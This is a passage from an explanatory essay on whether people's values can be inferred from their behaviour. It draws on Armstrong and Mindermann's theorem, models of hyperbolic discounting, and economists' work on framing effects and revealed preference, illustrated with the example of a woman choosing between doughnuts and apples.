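Part of this argument depends on the programming language. The shortest programs for the same task in any two languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the pair and can be arbitrarily large. Someone could invent a language in which "0" stands for the realistic account of Mara and every rival account takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like adding a minus sign take only short programs. Ordinary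 programming languages qualify, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem.

For a reasonable language, they prove that a reversed explanation is about as simple as the original and that the degenerate ones are among the simplest. They only conjecture that realistic explanations are clearly more complex. This would be hard to prove, because "realistic" here means matching human judgements about what is rational, which nobody has formally defined. They argue that those judgements involve a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the amounts people would pay for various goods changed when they thought about the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

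Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot single out a realistic explanation. Nothing can be much simpler than the degenerate explanations, so a realistic one could at best be about as simple. The colleague would then have no answer, instead of a preference for a wrong one.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann get similar results when they count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but someone could still describe Mara as following rules on weekdays and, at weekends, wanting exactly what she does.

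### Looking inside

If behaviour isn't enough, perhaps the colleague could study how Mara reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may stay in because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, or because she is in love with Bob, wants him to win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the pair.

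Her reasoning could show which it is. In one case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above half; in the other she estimates it from Bob's manner and stays in if it is below half. But anyone trying to learn this from her brain activity would first have to know that a certain pattern represents her chance of winning and not Bob's.

Even a complete account of the mechanism may not be enough to infer values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal presentation of the theorem, describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then keeps pressing another. We could say that the machine wants to press the first button and the switch overrides it, that it always wanted to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or that the switch changes what it wants. One reader objected that the machine, like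 a retractable pen, doesn't want anything.

That describes the machine fairly, but the same question comes up about people. Suppose Mara starts taking a weight-loss drug and switches to apples. The drug may have suppressed her wants, changed them, or let her act on a wish she had all along. Knowing exactly what the drug does to her brain would not settle this unless we also knew which brain changes make someone better at getting what they want.

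### What people already assume

Nobody who knows Mara would seriously wonder whether she is contrary Mara, and people agree about each other's wants all the time. They can do this because they share what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone, and their agreement doesn't show that behaviour alone reveals wants.

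Asking Mara doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is another piece of behaviour. Contrary Mara also says that she loves doughnuts, because that is what she least wants to say.

This seems right, but it is less worrying than it sounds. To dismiss contrary Mara, the colleague only has to assume that people do what they want more often than the opposite, and hardly anyone would give that up. But shared assumptions don't settle the harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

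### Modelling known mistakes

A researcher can write some of these assumptions into a model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give rewards much more weight when they are very close in time. In a simple version, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay.

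Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to Mara and lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 10, and she divides each value by one plus the number of minutes it takes to get there. The doughnut shop is four minutes away, and the café is two minutes further along the same road. When she sets out, the doughnut is worth 6/5, or 1.2, and the café 10/7, or about 1.4, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café only 10/3, or about 3.3, so she goes in. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a back street that reaches the café in seven minutes, because lunch would still be worth 10/8, or 1.25, compared with 1.2 for the doughnut.

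Evans and colleagues' model allows for people who don't discount future rewards, people who discount them but don't expect to give in to temptation, and people who discount them and plan for that temptation. It uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's wants, beliefs and type together. In one test, somebody walking around a small town ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long route to the café. The model inferred a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A model without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café trip as noise.

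When the researchers showed 50 people the same three walks, 54% of them also inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was seven points, so the true split could easily be even, but the result suggests that many people don't just count choices. The comparison shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but not that either are correct, because nobody knew what the walker wanted.

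The data help here, since the detour is hard to explain without temptation, a false belief or a lot of noise. But they only help choose among the kinds of people the researchers put into the model. All of those people lean towards whatever seems best to them at the time, so the model excludes contrary Mara from the start. The 59% also depends on how likely the researchers assumed very noisy choices were, and it rises if they assume such choices are less likely.

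A model can also leave out an important mistake. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a list of known biases depends on what psychologists happen to have discovered. Some researchers have proposed learning people's biases from the same data as their preferences, but without limits on what the biases can be, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies again. One limit that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour is that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. This would exclude contrary Mara, but it is another assumption about the planner.

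### Inferring values from other values

Anyone can guess that Mara doesn't want a scorpion in her bedroom, though she has probably never had to show it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that we can infer some of a person's values from others. People want many things only as a means to something else, and scorpions are bad for nearly everything people care about.

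The inference also works with numbers. Suppose Miriam doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, but catching flu would be worth −100 to her. If she thinks that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, then being vaccinated is worth

(0.04 × −100) − (0.10 × −100) = 6.

An observer who sees a woman get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu. An ordinary utility function can assign high numbers to both being vaccinated and not having flu, but it can't represent that she wants to be vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu.

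This could help Mara's colleague a lot in inferring her values from her preferences. If she eats apples, sees her dentist regularly and walks to work, a concern for health explains all three and predicts that she will wear a seat belt. But the method requires knowing what she believes, and it assumes that she pursues her aims sensibly. A Mara who hated being healthy but always acted against her own aims would eat the same apples and wear the same seat belt, and her opposite values would fit together just as well. The structure of someone's values can extend what we already know about those values, but it can't provide that initial knowledge, and de Font-Reaulx treats how to get it as a separate problem.

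### Which choices should count

Economists who advise on policy usually assume that people mostly do what they want. They must decide what to do when people choose differently for no apparent reason, for example when a form lists a different option first.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule that x is better than y for someone if they never choose y when x is available. This must hold under all *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but the analyst considers irrelevant to how good the options are. If Mara takes the doughnut over the apple wherever they are on the counter, then by this rule the doughnut is better for her. If she takes whichever is at the front, the rule doesn't rank them, and Bernheim and Rangel advise economists to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

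Even inconsistent choices can't make this ranking go in a circle. Suppose Mara takes the doughnut over the apple, the apple over the rice cake, and the rice cake over the doughnut. When offered all three, she has to take one, say the doughnut. The rice cake then no longer counts as better than the doughnut, because she has taken the doughnut with a rice cake available. The doughnut is still better than the apple, and the apple better than the rice cake, but between the doughnut and the rice cake, neither ranks above the other. Taking the apple or the rice cake would also have broken the circle.

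Bernheim and Rangel want policy to respect choices because they are choices, and they don't claim to find the hidden preferences behind them. They therefore don't have to decide which explanation of Mara's choices is true. But their rule often gives little guidance. If she sometimes takes each snack for no reason that anyone can identify, as in the record of 73 doughnuts and 27 apples, the rule doesn't rank them.

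The rule becomes more useful if the economist leaves out some choices, such as those people make when they are confused. But somebody has to decide which ones to leave out. People disagree, for example, about whether to go by the apples Mara requests the day before or the doughnut she takes on the day. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

### People whom the frame doesn't sway

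Researchers often see each person choose only once, so they can't check whether that person would have chosen differently under other conditions. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what researchers can still learn from a group. A *frame* is a feature of the situation that affects choices but not what people want. In the paper's example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out.

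Suppose that the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and that a default never pushes anyone towards the other option. The customers then fall into three groups:

| What they would do | Share of customers |
|---|---|
| Share their data under either policy | 40% |
| Keep it private under either policy | 35% |
| Follow the default | 25% |

The 40% who opt in go against the default, so they would share their data under the other policy too. Likewise, the 35% who opt out would withhold their data under either policy. Together, these consistent customers make up 75% of the total, and if they choose what they prefer, 40/75 of them, or 53%, prefer to share. Among all customers, the proportion who prefer to share must be between 40% and 65%, depending on what the 25% who follow the default want.

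The width of that range depends heavily on the assumption about defaults. Some customers might dislike being steered and always do the opposite of the default. If as many as 35% did, the same data would imply that only 5% of customers are consistent, and the percentage who prefer to share could be anything from 5 to 100.

The same arithmetic works for the pension plan that Madrian and Shea studied, which 49% of employees joined under one system and 86% under the other. The default didn't sway 63% of employees, and 78% of those (49/63) preferred to be in the plan. Goldin and Reck analysed similar pension data and also found that most consistent employees wanted to enrol. But how easily the default swayed people was related to what they preferred, so the consistent employees didn't represent the rest. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing people of similar age or income, if they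 assume that such people have similar preferences.

The method also fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who always take a smaller payment now over a larger one later, whichever is the default. These people count as consistent, even if on reflection they would rather wait. Contrary Mara would too, and only the assumption that consistent people choose what they prefer excludes her.

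### Is there a preference to find?

None of these methods shows what people who follow the default really want. Many of those people may not prefer either option. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accuse many behavioural economists of ignoring this possibility. When someone's choices depend on how an option looks or where it is, these economists call some of the choices mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes each person has a perfectly rational inner self, whose preferences would be clear if human psychology didn't get in the way.

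In one experiment, students put a median value of $3.12 on a coffee mug when choosing between the mug and money, and $7.12 when the researchers had first given them the mug and then offered to buy it back. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called Joe who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is more prominent. If Joe had unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, but the same feelings, he would know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts didn't settle which is better for him, he might still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent, and taking it would not be an error of reasoning. An economist would then have no hidden preference to recover.

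This objection is convincing for cake and fruit, and probably for many everyday choices. It is much weaker where one option is plainly better by a standard the person accepts. Infante and colleagues concede that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake. The objection also has little force against methods that don't need everyone to have a preference. Bernheim and Rangel's method can leave cake and fruit unranked, although Infante and colleagues say that leaving out suspect choices comes close to the approach they criticise. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks people swayed by a default have no preference that matters can stop at the 53%.

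Economists may also be able to correct inconsistent preferences without imagining an inner self. *The econ within or the econ above* argues that they can do so by asking whether a person's preferences fit together, instead of what flawless reasoning would have produced. But preferences can fit together in more than one way. Joe would be consistent whether he always took the cake or always took the fruit.

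### Assumptions to state

An analyst who says what someone wants has relied on assumptions like these, and should say which:

| Assumption | If it is wrong | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| People do what they want more often than the opposite. | Every inferred want may be backwards. | No record of behaviour alone, though nearly everyone accepts it |
| The person has a preference between these options. | The analyst reports a preference that doesn't exist. | The same choice when the order, position and default change |
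| The person's mistakes are of certain kinds. | A mistake that the person keeps making looks like a preference. | Separate tests for false beliefs, habit and temptation |
| Certain features of the situation don't matter to the person. | The analyst dismisses one of the person's reasons as a distraction. | The person's own account, or a refusal to pay to change the feature |
| Some choices are better evidence than others. | The analyst's own values decide the result. | Signs that the person was confused, or later wanted to undo the choice |
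| People whose preferences are unclear resemble the others. | An average for the group is wrong. | Similar results among people of different ages, incomes and so on |

The evidence in the last column helps only if the assumption in the top row is true, because contrary Mara would pass the same tests. An analyst can reasonably make that assumption without defending it each time. The other assumptions are more open to dispute, so it helps to report how much the conclusion would change without them, as Goldin and Reck do by giving a range.

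The colleague could do the same in a few lines. If Mara generally does what she wants, knew what was in the box and doesn't care which snack is nearer the door, she probably prefers a doughnut to an apple at ten in the morning. If what she asks for the day before is better evidence than what she takes, she prefers the apple.
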